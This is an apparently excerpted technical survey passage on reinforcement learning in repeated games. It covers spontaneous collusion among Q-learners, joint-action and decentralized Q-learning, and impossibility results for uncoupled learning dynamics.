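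Wunder and colleagues simulated a case of the second kind with a step of 0.0001. The players earned about 2.75 and 2.45 on average, compared with 1 at the equilibrium. Their play cycled chaotically. One player exploited the other for a while, the exploited player began to defect in return, and both then went back to cooperating. The length of the cooperative phases is proportional to 1/ε, so they last longer when experiments are rarer.

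### How much experimentation prevents cooperation

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this link between independent learners "spontaneous coupling". In their version of the game, two players each have 2 dollars and can keep them or put them into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With *g* = 1.5, doubling the payoffs and subtracting 3 gives the payoffs used above.

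They assume that both players start with the same estimates and again consider very small steps. The cycles then shrink to a single point where both actions have the same estimate *z*, and the players divide their time between cooperation and defection. If τ is the share of time in which they prefer to cooperate, the gains and losses of each estimate must balance. For the payoffs above and an experiment rate of 0.1, this means

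τ · 0.95 · (2.85 − *z*) = (1 − τ) · 0.05 · (*z* − 0.15), for cooperating

τ · 0.05 · (3.85 − *z*) = (1 − τ) · 0.95 · (*z* − 1.15), for defecting

The solution with lasting cooperation has *z* at about 2.85 and τ at about 0.97. Such a solution exists only if the experiment rate is below

1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*)

Above this threshold, the players end up defecting whatever symmetric estimates they start with. Below it, the outcome depends on the starting estimates. The threshold is 18 percent for *g* = 1.2, 42 percent for *g* = 1.5 and 67 percent for *g* = 1.8, all above the usual experimentation rates of 10 percent or less.

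If the players start with different estimates, the equations can behave chaotically and the proof no longer applies. But Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations with a step of 0.05 showed similar cycles, and the formula for τ matched the observed share of cooperation well.

### Does defection win in the end?

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion for a class of two-player games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and price competition between sellers of identical goods. If the step size stays fixed and the experiment rate goes to zero, both players prefer the equilibrium action in the only stochastically stable state.

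The two results describe different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza fix the experiment rate and shrink the steps until chance can no longer move the players out of the cooperative pattern. With a fixed step, an unlucky series of experiments can eventually lead them to lasting defection.

Xu and Zhao's proof compares how easily players leave each state. Mutual cooperation can persist indefinitely without experiments, but a series of single experiments, far apart in time, is enough to end it. If only the row player experiments, each round of defection lowers the column player's estimates, and eventually the column player stops returning to cooperation. In the table above, for example, its estimate for defecting falls from 2.60 to 2.29.

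The players leave mutual defection only if both try cooperating in the same period, because a player who tries it alone receives 0. At an experiment rate of 0.1, both try it in only one in 39 of the periods in which at least one does. If both players' estimates of the value of cooperating are at their average of 0.15, it takes about four joint attempts in a row to make cooperation attractive.

But lasting defection can take an extremely long time to arrive. Xu and Zhao simulated two sellers choosing among 100 prices and found that the waiting time grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor. A high discount factor inflates the estimates for bad prices. Suppose a seller earns 1 per period at its usual price and has a discount factor of 0.9, so its estimate for that price is 10. If it tries a low price that earns only 0.3, the update moves the low price's estimate towards 0.3 +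 0.9 · 10 = 9.3, although always charging that price would be worth only 3. Sellers who undercut each other down to such prices earn less than they estimated and return to higher prices. Each round of undercutting lowers the inflated estimates, but further experiments raise them again.

How players experiment also matters. In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) studied learners without memory as they stop experimenting, and found that whether they cooperate or defect depends on how the learning rate relates to the payoffs. According to Xu and Zhao, he showed that mutual cooperation can be stochastically stable under logit choice. At low temperatures, logit players may hardly ever test defection once its estimated value is low, whereas ε-greedy players test it equally often whatever its estimated value.

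### Design choices that restore defection

The most reliable remedy is to update both estimates at the same average rate. The difference between them then moves steadily towards 1, because defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating in this game. Ordinary Q-learners go wrong because they compare a recent payoff from one action with an old payoff from the other. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that, in the limit of small steps, players who update their estimates at equal rates learn to play a dominant action in any game where everyone has one, provided that all players keep trying all their actions.

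One way to equalise the rates is to update the unplayed action too, using the payoff it would have given against the other player's actual choice. Xu and Zhao show that in their class of games, this makes the equilibrium the only lasting outcome even without experiments. But the player must then observe or work out the missing payoff, so the rule is no longer completely uncoupled. Dividing the step by the probability of the chosen action, as in individual Q-learning, equalises the average rates without extra information. With two actions, the reference step must then be smaller than ε/2 to keep the actual step below 1.

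Raising the experiment rate above Banchio and Mantegazza's threshold also prevents sustained cooperation in their model, but the players then choose at random much of the time. Stopping experiments altogether doesn't reliably prevent it, because the players can then cooperate forever if their estimates of the value of defecting happen to be low.

Changing the step size has less predictable effects. In Xu and Zhao's simulations with a discount factor of 0.75, shrinking the step first lengthened the wait for the equilibrium, then shortened it sharply, then lengthened it again. Smaller steps mean more updates before the estimates are right, but they also limit how much each experiment with a bad price inflates that price's estimate. The wait was much shorter when at least one seller never experimented with unprofitable prices, but a seller would need to know which prices are unprofitable to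 avoid them.

### Q-learners that remember past actions

A Q-learner with one period of memory keeps a separate estimate for each action after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous period, instead of one estimate per action. It can therefore learn a strategy such as "cooperate only if we both cooperated last time". The term for future payoffs now matters, because the player can learn that defecting today leads to lower payoffs tomorrow.

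Cooperation between such players may be an equilibrium of the repeated game. Under win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, a player cooperates if both took the same action last time and defects otherwise. When both follow this strategy, a player who defects once gains 1 immediately. Both then defect in the next period, when the player gets 2 less than from cooperation, and return to cooperation afterward. Without experiments, defecting therefore doesn't benefit the player if the discount factor is above one half.

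*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves that Q-learners can move from constant defection to Pavlov if their starting estimates are optimistic enough. With a discount factor of 0.6 and no experiments, constant defection lowers the estimate for defecting after mutual defection towards 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. If the estimate for cooperating there is higher, both players start to cooperate after mutual defection. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two outcomes, which makes defecting after mutual cooperation worth 4.375. If their estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation exceeds 4.375, they begin to cooperate there too and have reached Pavlov. Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to small positive experiment rates. However, their two players share one table of estimates,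 which makes it much easier for them to change strategy together.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study separate learners who never stop experimenting and so keep moving between strategies. Meylahn and Schäfer predict how much time the learners spend on cooperative strategies from how easily errors can reverse a learner's preferences. For each equilibrium, they find the situation in which the better action's advantage over the other is smallest.

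With the payoffs above and no experiments, the smallest advantage, in units of one period's payoff, is 1 under constant defection and 2δ − 1 under Pavlov, where δ is the discount factor. Pavlov is therefore always more fragile than constant defection, even when it is an equilibrium. If the payoff from mutual cooperation were 3.5 instead of 3, Pavlov would be more robust at discount factors above 0.6, or above about 0.77 with an experiment rate of 0.1.

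Meylahn and Schäfer tested this rule of thumb on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning parameters, with runs of 200 million periods. It scored between 0.85 and 0.95 at predicting whether cooperation would dominate, where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. They tested only step sizes and experiment rates of at least 0.1, because play with lower values often had not stabilised by the end of a run.

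The best-known simulations with memory are those of Calvano and co-authors (2020), whose pricing algorithms condition on past prices. Xu and Zhao describe the strategies these algorithms learned as similar to grim trigger, in which a deviation from high prices brings lasting punishment. Such strategies can form an equilibrium of the repeated game, so prices above the stage-game equilibrium do not show that the algorithms failed to learn. Because learners without memory can also produce high prices, through outdated estimates, Calvano and co-authors looked for punishment in the strategies themselves. Abada and Lambin object that even apparent punishments may be a by-product of the experiment rate falling to zero during learning. To settle this in a given simulation, one has to check whether a seller could gain by deviating from its learned strategy while its rival keeps to its own.

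## Q-learning with observed actions or coordinated exploration

A Q-learner that sees only its own payoffs cannot tell when an action's payoff has dropped just because another player switched actions. Players can avoid this problem if they see one another's actions or all keep their behaviour fixed while they learn.

None of the methods below requires players to know the others' payoff functions in advance, but Nash-Q players must see the payoffs the others receive.

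| Method | Sees others' actions | Sees others' payoffs | Shares a clock | Where play reaches pure Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-action learning | Yes | No | No | Partnership games, by an informal argument |
| Joint values with adaptive play or better replies | Yes | No | No | Generic weakly acyclic games |
| Nash-Q | Yes | Yes | No, but players must agree on an equilibrium | The guarantee covers only the estimates |
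| Common exploration phases | No | No | Yes | Weakly acyclic games |
| Unsynchronised phases | No | No | No | Weakly acyclic games |

### A value for every action profile

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, compared two kinds of Q-learner in partnership games. An independent learner keeps one estimate for each of its own actions, as in individual Q-learning, but doesn't divide its step by the action's probability. A joint-action learner keeps an estimate for every action profile and counts how often the other player has taken each action. In the stag hunt, if the other player has chosen A in a share *f* of past periods, the joint-action learner computes

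value of A = *f* · *Q*(A,A) + (1 − *f*) · *Q*(A,B)

It does the same for B and uses the two values in the logit rule. If the other player switches to B, the four estimates stay correct and only *f* has to change.

In the first test game, both players got 10 if their actions matched and 0 otherwise. The temperature started at 16 and fell by 10% each period. Both kinds of learner coordinated quickly, and the joint-action learners were only slightly faster. Claus and Boutilier explain that the logit rule uses only the averaged values, which are nearly the same as the average payoffs that an independent learner records.

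The count *f* can also be slow to change. After 1,000 periods in which the other stag hunter chose A, that hunter must choose B 667 times before *f* falls below 3/5 and B becomes the better reply. In early experiments, Claus and Boutilier had more success with forecasts based only on recent play.

Observing each other's actions does not by itself lead players to the best equilibrium. In the penalty game, both players receive the payoff shown, where *k* is zero or negative.

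| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10 | 0 | *k* |
| **2** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **3** | *k* | 0 | 10 |

While the other player still chooses almost at random, actions 1 and 3 earn about (10 + *k*)/3 on average, and action 2 earns 2/3. Action 2 therefore looks best whenever *k* is below −8. With *k* = −100, the players are almost certain to settle on (2,2), where they get 2 instead of 10.

The table of a joint-action learner at (2,2) still shows that a payoff of 10 is possible. Claus and Boutilier tried several ways of using this information, including valuing each action at the average of its expected payoff and its highest entry in the table. With *k* = −10 and a partner who chooses at random, this gives action 1 a value of 5 and action 2 a value of 1.33. Players who used this rule reached an equilibrium worth 10. Those who used only the highest entries did badly because actions 1 and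 3 then had the same value whatever the partner did, so the players kept mismatching. These were preliminary experiments in a single game.

In the climbing game, learners reach an equilibrium by a detour.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a random partner, action 3 is best for both players, so they begin at (3,3), which is not an equilibrium. The row player then discovers that action 2 pays 6 instead of 5. After it switches, the column player discovers that action 2 pays 7 instead of 6. They stay at (2,2), although (1,1) would pay each of them 11.

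Claus and Boutilier conclude that in partnership games, the probability of equilibrium play approaches one for both kinds of learner. This result requires exploration to fade while every player keeps trying each of its own actions. They argue informally that simultaneous exploration becomes rare, so one player at a time will find a better reply.

Joint-action learners, however, also have a problem if players rarely explore at the same time. Suppose two players each explore with probability 1/*t* in period *t*. Each explores infinitely often, but they explore together with probability 1/*t*², and these probabilities have a finite sum. Some action profiles may therefore occur only a few times, and the estimates for those profiles may stay wrong forever. The cooling schedule in the first test game ends exploration even sooner, since the temperature is only about 0.08 after 50 periods.

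### Adaptive play and better replies with estimated payoffs

*Convergent Learning Algorithms for Unknown Reward Games* (Chapman, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) shows how slowly exploration has to fade for players' payoff estimates to converge. Each player sees all actions and receives their own payoff with random noise. If each of *N* players takes each of its actions with probability at least *c* · *t*^(−1/*N*), where *c* is a positive constant, then every action profile has a probability of at least *c*^*N*/*t*. The sum of these probabilities over time is infinite, so every profile keeps occurring and the estimates converge to the true average payoffs with probability one.

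The players can then use learning rules designed for known payoffs. Chapman and colleagues adapted two of them:

- **Adaptive play**, which Young introduced in 1993. A player remembers the last *m* action profiles, draws *k* of them at random and takes the best reply to the others' actions in this sample.
- **Better replies with inertia**. With a fixed probability, a player repeats its last action. Otherwise it chooses among actions that would do better against the play it remembers.

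In both cases the players also explore at random, with a probability proportional to *t*^(−1/(*mN*)).

Chapman and colleagues proved that the probability of being at a pure Nash equilibrium in period *t* then approaches one in generic weakly acyclic games. In a generic game, a small change in any payoff does not change the equilibria, so every pure equilibrium is strict. The result holds in all these games for better replies with inertia. Adaptive play also requires that players can reach an equilibrium from every profile through single-player best replies, and that *k* is at most *m*/(*L* + 2), where *L* is the greatest number of best replies needed from any profile. Generic potential games satisfy the payoff conditions for both rules, but a player using adaptive play must still know enough about the game to choose *m* and *k*.

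The proof uses the fact that best replies do not change if the estimates are only slightly wrong. After some finite time, all estimates are accurate enough that the players behave exactly as if they knew their payoffs. Exploration fades slowly enough that the starting point stops affecting play, and in the long run the players spend almost all periods at strict equilibria. They can still move from one equilibrium to another, but they stay at each for longer and longer.

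The main drawback is the size of the table. With 10 players and three actions each, every player must estimate 3¹⁰ = 59,049 values, compared with three in individual Q-learning. With 20 players, the number is about 3.5 billion. Exploration also fades more slowly with more players. Even without the additional factor *m*, halving the exploration rate with 10 players takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many periods.

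Both problems are smaller if each player's payoff depends on only a few other players. If the 10 players sit in a circle and only a player's two neighbours affect that player's payoff, each player needs 27 estimates. An exploration rate proportional to *t*^(−1/3) is enough to keep those estimates accurate.

Chapman and colleagues tested the rules in a noisy three-player potential game with two actions each and two pure equilibria, one of which gives every player 5 on average and the other 2. After 800 periods, 83 percent of play was at an equilibrium under adaptive play and 86 percent under better replies. Without the random exploration, both figures would have been above 96 percent. The adaptive players, who had a memory of eight periods, were still exploring in about 9 percent of periods, and would still explore in 7 percent after a million periods.

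Independent learners with slowly fading exploration also reached about 97 percent, but only after 10,000 periods. Seeing the others' actions therefore mainly made learning faster in this game. With Claus and Boutilier's rapid cooling, joint-action learners stopped improving at about 92 percent and independent learners at less than 60 percent.

Chapman and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for generic games that are not weakly acyclic. If players switch actions according to how much they regret not having played something else, the frequencies of action profiles approach the set of correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each player receives a recommended action from a common random source, and no player gains by disobeying. Nash equilibria are a special case of correlated equilibria.

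Wang and Pavel, in *A Modified Q-Learning Algorithm for Potential Games*, avoid the large tables by returning to one estimate for each of a player's own actions. Their players do not observe one another. They use constant step sizes to learn faster, but as a result they approach only an approximate equilibrium.

### Nash-Q and the others' payoffs

Hu and Wellman designed Nash-Q for stochastic games, in which actions affect the next stage game. Each player keeps a table of estimates for every player, including itself. In a game with only one state, the update for player *j*'s value of the action profile *a* is

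new *Q*ⱼ(*a*) = *Q*ⱼ(*a*) + α · (*u*ⱼ + γ · *N*ⱼ − *Q*ⱼ(*a*))

Here *u*ⱼ is player *j*'s latest payoff, γ is the discount factor, and *N*ⱼ is what player *j* would get at a Nash equilibrium of the game formed by the current estimates. A player needs everyone's estimates to find that equilibrium, so each player must see everyone's actions and payoffs.

If γ is zero, each table converges to its player's true payoffs, provided every profile keeps occurring and the step sizes shrink at the usual rate. The players then know the whole game and could compute an equilibrium directly, but they still have to choose the same one. If γ is positive, the values also depend on which equilibrium the players expect. In the stag hunt with γ = 0.5, the value of (A,A) is 10 if everyone expects (A,A) in future and 9 if everyone expects (B,B).

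Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, object that these methods require players to exchange their actions and objectives, compute an equilibrium in every period, and sometimes agree on which one to play. These methods also need more memory than joint-action learning. With 10 players and three actions each, every player must store 590,490 values.

When γ is positive, the standard convergence proof needs small errors in the tables to cause only small errors in *N*ⱼ. This can fail, because a slight change in payoffs can make an equilibrium disappear and force the players to use another with very different payoffs. The proof therefore assumes that every game formed by the estimates during learning has an equilibrium of one of two special types, and that the players always use the same type:

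- **A global optimum** gives every player its highest payoff in the whole game.
- **A saddle point** is a Nash equilibrium at which no player loses when others deviate.

The true payoffs of the stag hunt satisfy the first condition, because both players get their highest payoff at (A,A). But the estimates can violate it almost immediately. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the players choose (A,B) in the first period and (B,A) in the second. With γ = 0.5 and a step of 0.1, the row player's highest estimate is then for (B,A), and the column player's is for (A,B). The estimated game has neither a global optimum nor a saddle point, so the theorem no longer applies, though learning may still succeed. Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that the estimates converge, while play depends on how the players choose and explore.

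### Holding behaviour fixed during exploration

In Arslan and Yüksel's approach, by contrast, players observe only their own actions and payoffs, and need not know that other players exist. However, they must share a timetable that divides play into exploration phases.

In a repeated stage game, each player begins a phase with a baseline action and keeps it until the phase ends. In each period, it takes the baseline action with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks one of its actions at random. It updates its estimates throughout, but they do not affect its choices until the end of the phase. It then does the following:

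1. It lists all actions whose estimated value is within a tolerance δ of the best.
2. If its baseline action is on the list, it keeps that action.
3. Otherwise, it keeps the baseline action with probability λ, called inertia, and with probability 1 − λ switches to a random action from the list.

Because no player changes its baseline action during a phase, the average payoff from each action stays fixed. So each player faces the single-learner problem that Q-learning was designed for, and its estimates become accurate if the phase is long enough.

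The exploration rate ρ must be small because players learn the value of their actions against partners who sometimes experiment. With ρ = 0.1, a stag hunter whose partner has the baseline action A meets A in 95 percent of periods. It learns that A is worth 4.8 and B 3.05, instead of 5 and 3. These errors don't change its choice, but larger ones could. Arslan and Yüksel's bounds on ρ and δ depend on the smallest difference between the values of a player's actions, which the players do not know. For the stag hunt with δ = 1, any ρ below 0.25 is small enough.

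Inertia prevents players from endlessly switching actions at the same time. At (A,B), both players in the stag hunt want to change their action. If both always did so, they would alternate between (B,A) and (A,B). With λ = 0.5, there is a 50 percent chance after each phase that exactly one of them switches, which takes them to an equilibrium, so they need two phases on average if their estimates are accurate.

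The same argument works in any game where a sequence of single-player best replies leads from every profile to a pure equilibrium. There is always some chance that the right players switch in the right order while the others stay put. Once the players reach an equilibrium, accurate estimates give them no reason to leave. If ρ and δ are small enough, Arslan and Yüksel prove that

- with sufficiently long phases, the baseline actions form a pure Nash equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε in every late phase, for any chosen ε above zero;
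- if the phases also grow fast enough, the baseline actions converge to a pure Nash equilibrium with probability one.

These results concern baseline actions, which players do not always choose. With ρ = 0.1, two stag hunters who have settled on (A,A) both choose A in only about 90 percent of periods.

A second version of the algorithm covers all weakly acyclic games, including those where players must sometimes make an improving move that isn't a best reply. In each phase, each player compares its baseline action with one randomly chosen alternative and may switch if the alternative is clearly better.

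The phase length needed depends on the game. Arslan and Yüksel simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players also saw a noisy signal of whether both had cooperated in the previous period. Each player could make its action depend on the signal, which gave 16 combinations of policies, two of which were equilibria. The players were at an equilibrium in 26 percent of phases when phases lasted 10 periods, 93 percent when they lasted 100 and 99 percent when they lasted 1,000. In a phase of 10 periods, a player with ρ = 0.1 explores only once on average, so it often must judge the alternatives on almost no evidence.

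### Better equilibria and separate clocks

The original algorithms may settle on any pure equilibrium. In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019), Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel aim for an equilibrium that gives every player its highest possible payoff, such as (A,A) in the stag hunt. Their players remember how well they did and search among their policies at random, but they still need common phases.

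*Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) removes the shared clock. Each player sets its own phases, so others may change their actions while it is still learning. The players therefore use a constant step size instead of one that shrinks during the phase.

Suppose a player takes an action 1,000 times during a phase, and the other player switches halfway through. With a step of 1/*n* for the *n*th payoff, the estimate is a plain average, so the outdated payoffs still make up half of it. With a constant step of 0.02, their combined weight falls below 0.005 percent. However, the estimate never fully settles. If the payoffs vary independently around a fixed average, the estimate keeps about 1 percent of their variance.

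A constant step size does not help if another player switches just before the phase ends. Inertia has a second use here. Dissatisfied players often keep their actions anyway, so there are stretches in which nobody switches and all estimates can catch up.

Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that, in games that are weakly acyclic under best replies, the players' policies are at equilibrium with probability as close to one as desired, given suitable parameters. This is weaker than the earlier guarantee of convergence with probability one, because constant step sizes always leave some risk of a misleading estimate.

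They add that the same changes could let related algorithms run without a shared clock, including one for symmetric games in which dissatisfied players search at random. In games that are not weakly acyclic, players can at least reach a minimal set of policies that they never leave through best replies, even if several players switch at once, but they may keep cycling within that set.

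## Limits on learning without knowing others' payoffs

The guarantees for Q-learners cover particular classes of games, such as zero-sum, potential and weakly acyclic games. For any single game, a rule that leads to equilibrium is trivial to find, because each player can play its part of an equilibrium from the start. The hard task is to find one rule that leads to equilibrium in every game when all players follow it, without any player's behaviour depending on the others' payoff functions.

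Whether such a rule exists depends on what players observe, how much they remember and what counts as reaching an equilibrium. The table lists the main results for rules with random choices. All the positive results hold with probability one. Hart and Mas-Colell proved the results for observed actions in 2006, for rules that do not depend on the date. Talebi credits most of the other results to Babichenko and Young. An approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, is a profile of mixed actions in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating.

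| What players use | Target | Sense of "reach" | Games | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions in the last period | Pure equilibrium | Play stays there for good | All that have one | No |
| All actions in the last two periods | Pure equilibrium | Play stays there for good | All that have one | Yes |
| All actions in a fixed number of recent periods | Approximate equilibrium | Choice probabilities converge | All | No |
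| All actions, with finite memory | Approximate equilibrium | Choice probabilities converge | All | Yes |
| Own actions and payoffs | Pure equilibrium | Play stays there for good | Generic games that have one | No |
| Own actions and payoffs | Pure equilibrium | At least 1 − ε of the time | Generic games that have one | Yes |
| Own actions and payoffs | Pure equilibrium | At least 1 − ε of the time | All that have one | No |
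| Own actions and payoffs | Approximate equilibrium | Choice probabilities converge | Generic games | Yes |
| Own actions and payoffs | Approximate equilibrium | At least 1 − ε of the time | All | Yes |

### Why smooth deterministic rules fail

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem of 2003 concerns players who adjust their mixed actions smoothly and without randomness. Player *i*'s adjustment has the form

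d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *F*ᵢ(*x*; *u*ᵢ)

An uncoupled rule for player *i* may depend on everyone's current mixed actions *x*, but only on player *i*'s own payoff function *u*ᵢ. A rule is convergent if every solution approaches the equilibrium and small deviations near it shrink at an exponential rate. By the theorem, no uncoupled rule is convergent in every game with a single Nash equilibrium, even if the games considered have payoffs that differ only by arbitrarily small amounts.

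One of the two proofs uses a version of Jordan's three-player matching pennies. Player 1 wins 1 by showing a different face from player 2, player 2 by showing a different face from player 3, and player 3 by showing a different face from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

Now suppose that player 3 wins 1.1 instead of 1 when it shows heads against tails. To keep player 3 indifferent, player 1 must show heads with probability 1.1/2.1, about 0.524, while the other two still show heads with probability 1/2. A convergent rule must leave the players' strategies unchanged at this new equilibrium. But player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so under an uncoupled rule player 1 must also leave its strategy unchanged at (0.524, 1/2, 1/2) in the original game, where this profile is not an equilibrium.

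The same argument works for any probability close to 1/2 and for each of the three players. No player corrects its own deviation while the other two are at 1/2. All three diagonal entries of the matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium are therefore zero. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of these entries, which is zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts, and some deviations do not shrink exponentially.

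Near the equilibrium, each player's motion depends only on the next player's deviation. If each player lowers its probability of heads at a rate equal to the next player's deviation above 1/2, the eigenvalues are −1 and 0.5 ± 0.87*i*, where *i* here is the square root of −1, so play spirals outwards. Q-learners can settle in this game at a high temperature, but they settle at a QRE, which generally differs from the Nash equilibrium once the payoffs change slightly.

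Shapley and others had already shown that particular rules in which players move towards higher payoffs fail. Hart and Mas-Colell make no assumption about what players pursue, so they attribute the failure to players not knowing each other's payoffs. Yet if every player knows the current mixed actions and its own payoffs, that is enough to recognise an equilibrium, because each can check whether it is making a best reply.

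Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that in some games no continuous deterministic rule leads to the Nash equilibria from every starting point, even if the rule is coupled and uses everyone's payoffs. Their definition of convergence is strict and requires the equilibria to be the only states to which play can keep returning under arbitrarily small errors. The games in this proof are degenerate, but a similar result for approximate equilibria covers a set of games with positive measure. Neither theorem applies to players who search at random.

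### Random search with observed actions

In Hart and Mas-Colell's 2006 model, the players choose actions in separate periods and may randomise. Each sees everyone's actions and knows its own payoff function. The following rule then leads to a pure Nash equilibrium in every game that has one:

1. If all players took the same actions in the last two periods, and a player's action is a best reply to the others' actions, the player repeats it.
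2. Otherwise, the player picks one of its actions uniformly at random.

Suppose two stag hunters play (A,B) and then (B,B). Because the profile has changed, both randomise in the next period, although each has just played a best reply. With probability 1/4 they play (B,B) again. Both then see that the profile has repeated and that B is a best reply, so they play B for ever. If they had repeated (A,B), both would have found a better reply and kept randomising. Starting from random play, they take 10 periods on average to play the same equilibrium twice in a row.

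In other games, whatever happened in the last two periods, the players have a positive chance of playing the same pure equilibrium twice in a row soon afterwards. Because there are only finitely many two-period histories, this eventually happens with probability one.

Matching pennies with a third action, passing, shows that one period of recall is not enough. If one player passes, the other receives 1 whatever they do, but the player who passes receives 1 only if both pass.

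| | Heads | Tails | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Pass** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (Pass, Pass). A player with one period of recall must repeat any action that is a best reply, because the other player's payoffs might make the current profile the only pure equilibrium. At every profile in this game, at least one player is making a best reply, so two players who are not passing cannot both start to pass in the same period. Once one of them passes, the other receives 1 from every action and therefore repeats its current action, so they never reach (Pass, Pass).

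One period of recall can also fail in games without ties, as Hart and Mas-Colell show with a three-player example. When such a game has only two players, one period is enough.

For mixed equilibria, the players can look for repeated blocks of several periods. Each player checks whether its action frequencies in the block are nearly a best reply to the others' frequencies. Stag hunters who play (A,A) three times and (B,B) twice would pass this test even though their actions always match. To prevent this, Hart and Mas-Colell let each player occasionally repeat its previous action before continuing with the block. This randomly shifts the players' blocks relative to one another, so the frequencies of whole action profiles approach those of an approximate equilibrium.

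Such a search favours mixed equilibria, because more blocks fit them. In 100 of the 1,024 possible five-period blocks in the stag hunt, each player chooses A three times, but only one block consists of (A,A) throughout. The players are therefore likely to find the mixed equilibrium first, although it gives both of them a lower payoff than either pure one.

Learning rules that use only a fixed number of recent periods still cannot make the choice probabilities themselves converge. In matching pennies, play near the mixed equilibrium will eventually produce a long run of (heads, heads). A row player who remembers only this run cannot rule out a different game, in which the column player always prefers heads and (heads, heads) is the only equilibrium. To converge in both games, the row player would have to choose heads about half the time in the first and almost always in the second, even though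 its history and its own payoffs are the same in both.

Players with finite memory avoid this problem because they can store information from the distant past. Once they have found a suitable block, they stop updating their memory and randomise according to the stored frequencies from then on.

### What players can learn from their own payoffs

A player who sees only its own payoffs cannot tell whether the others have repeated their actions, and testing another action moves play away from a pure equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore expected that any successful rule of this kind would require players to keep experimenting even at an apparent equilibrium.

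Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proved that no completely uncoupled rule makes play settle at a pure equilibrium with probability one in almost all games that have such an equilibrium. An earlier version (Babichenko, 2010) contains a proof that, when players have finite memory, no such rule makes the share of periods at a pure equilibrium tend to one in almost all of these games.

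Players with finite memory can use only finitely many experimentation rates. They cannot keep lowering the rate forever, so they must either stop experimenting, and risk missing a better action, or continue at a rate above some minimum.

The weaker goal of being at equilibrium at least 1 − ε of the time allows these experiments. If two players each experiment in 0.5 percent of periods, neither does so in about 99 percent. If an experiment also moves play away from equilibrium once every 10,000 periods on average, and the players need 100 periods to return, they spend only about another 1 percent of the time away from it. Young's interactive trial-and-error rule meets the weaker standard in all games that have a pure equilibrium and are interdependent, meaning that any group of players can change the payoff of someone outside it.

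Without interdependence, even this standard can be impossible to meet. Suppose players 1 and 2 play matching pennies if player 3 chooses left and a coordination game if player 3 chooses right. Player 3 always receives 1. In every pure equilibrium of this game, player 3 chooses right. In a second game, left and right swap roles. Player 3's payoffs are the same in both games, so a completely uncoupled player 3 behaves the same way in both. It therefore cannot choose right 90 percent of the time in the first game and left 90 percent of the time in the second.

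Letting players observe each other's actions solves this problem. Under the two-period rule, either player 1 or player 2 is dissatisfied in matching pennies and eventually changes action, ending any repetition. Player 3 sees the change and searches again, even though its own payoff never varies.

Approximate equilibria are easier to reach because players can make experiments part of their mixed actions. If two stag hunters each choose A 99 percent of the time, the expected payoff is 4.96 from A and 3.01 from B. Each could gain only about 0.02 by giving up B, so they can test B indefinitely without leaving a 0.02-equilibrium. In the three-player example, players 1 and 2 can also choose heads and tails with equal probability when player 3 chooses left.

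Babichenko constructed a completely uncoupled rule with finite memory under which, with probability one, players eventually play an ε-equilibrium in every period. Talebi specifies that this result covers generic games. No finite-memory rule guarantees this in all games, but there is a completely uncoupled rule under which players are at an ε-equilibrium at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time in every game.

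### Regret testing

Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, had already shown how players could find mixed equilibria from their own payoffs. They describe a player who keeps tickets in a hat, each with the name of an action:

1. In every period of a long "day", the player draws a ticket, takes that action and puts the ticket back.
2. Now and then a telephone call distracts the player, who then picks an action uniformly at random.
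3. At the end of the day, the player compares its average payoff from each action during calls with its average payoff at other times. The difference estimates its regret at not having taken that action all day.
4. If any regret exceeds a tolerance, the player switches to a randomly chosen hat, and every possible mixture of tickets has a positive chance. Otherwise it keeps its hat.

With five tickets per hat, each stag hunter has six possible hats, so there are 36 pairs. Three of these pairs are equilibria of the stag hunt: both hats have five A tickets, both have three, or both have none. At every other pair, at least one player has a regret of 0.2 or more. So if calls are rare, the averages are accurate and the tolerance is 0.1, both players keep their hats only at the three equilibria. When both are dissatisfied and draw new hats, with each possible hat equally likely, they have a 1 in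 12 chance of drawing an equilibrium.

Random variation in the averages can still make a player abandon a good hat, though longer days make this rarer. The mistake is unlikely at (A,A), because B earns about 2 less than A there. At the mixed equilibrium, the true regrets are zero and the payoffs vary, so an error of 0.1 is enough to make a player abandon a good hat.

Foster and Young proved that, for any finite two-player game and any ε above zero, regret testing can be tuned so that the players' behaviour is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every sufficiently late time. This requires enough tickets, sufficiently long days, a small tolerance and rare calls. The theorem does not contradict the impossibility result for rules that use only a fixed number of recent periods, because the current hat depends on random draws that may have happened long ago.

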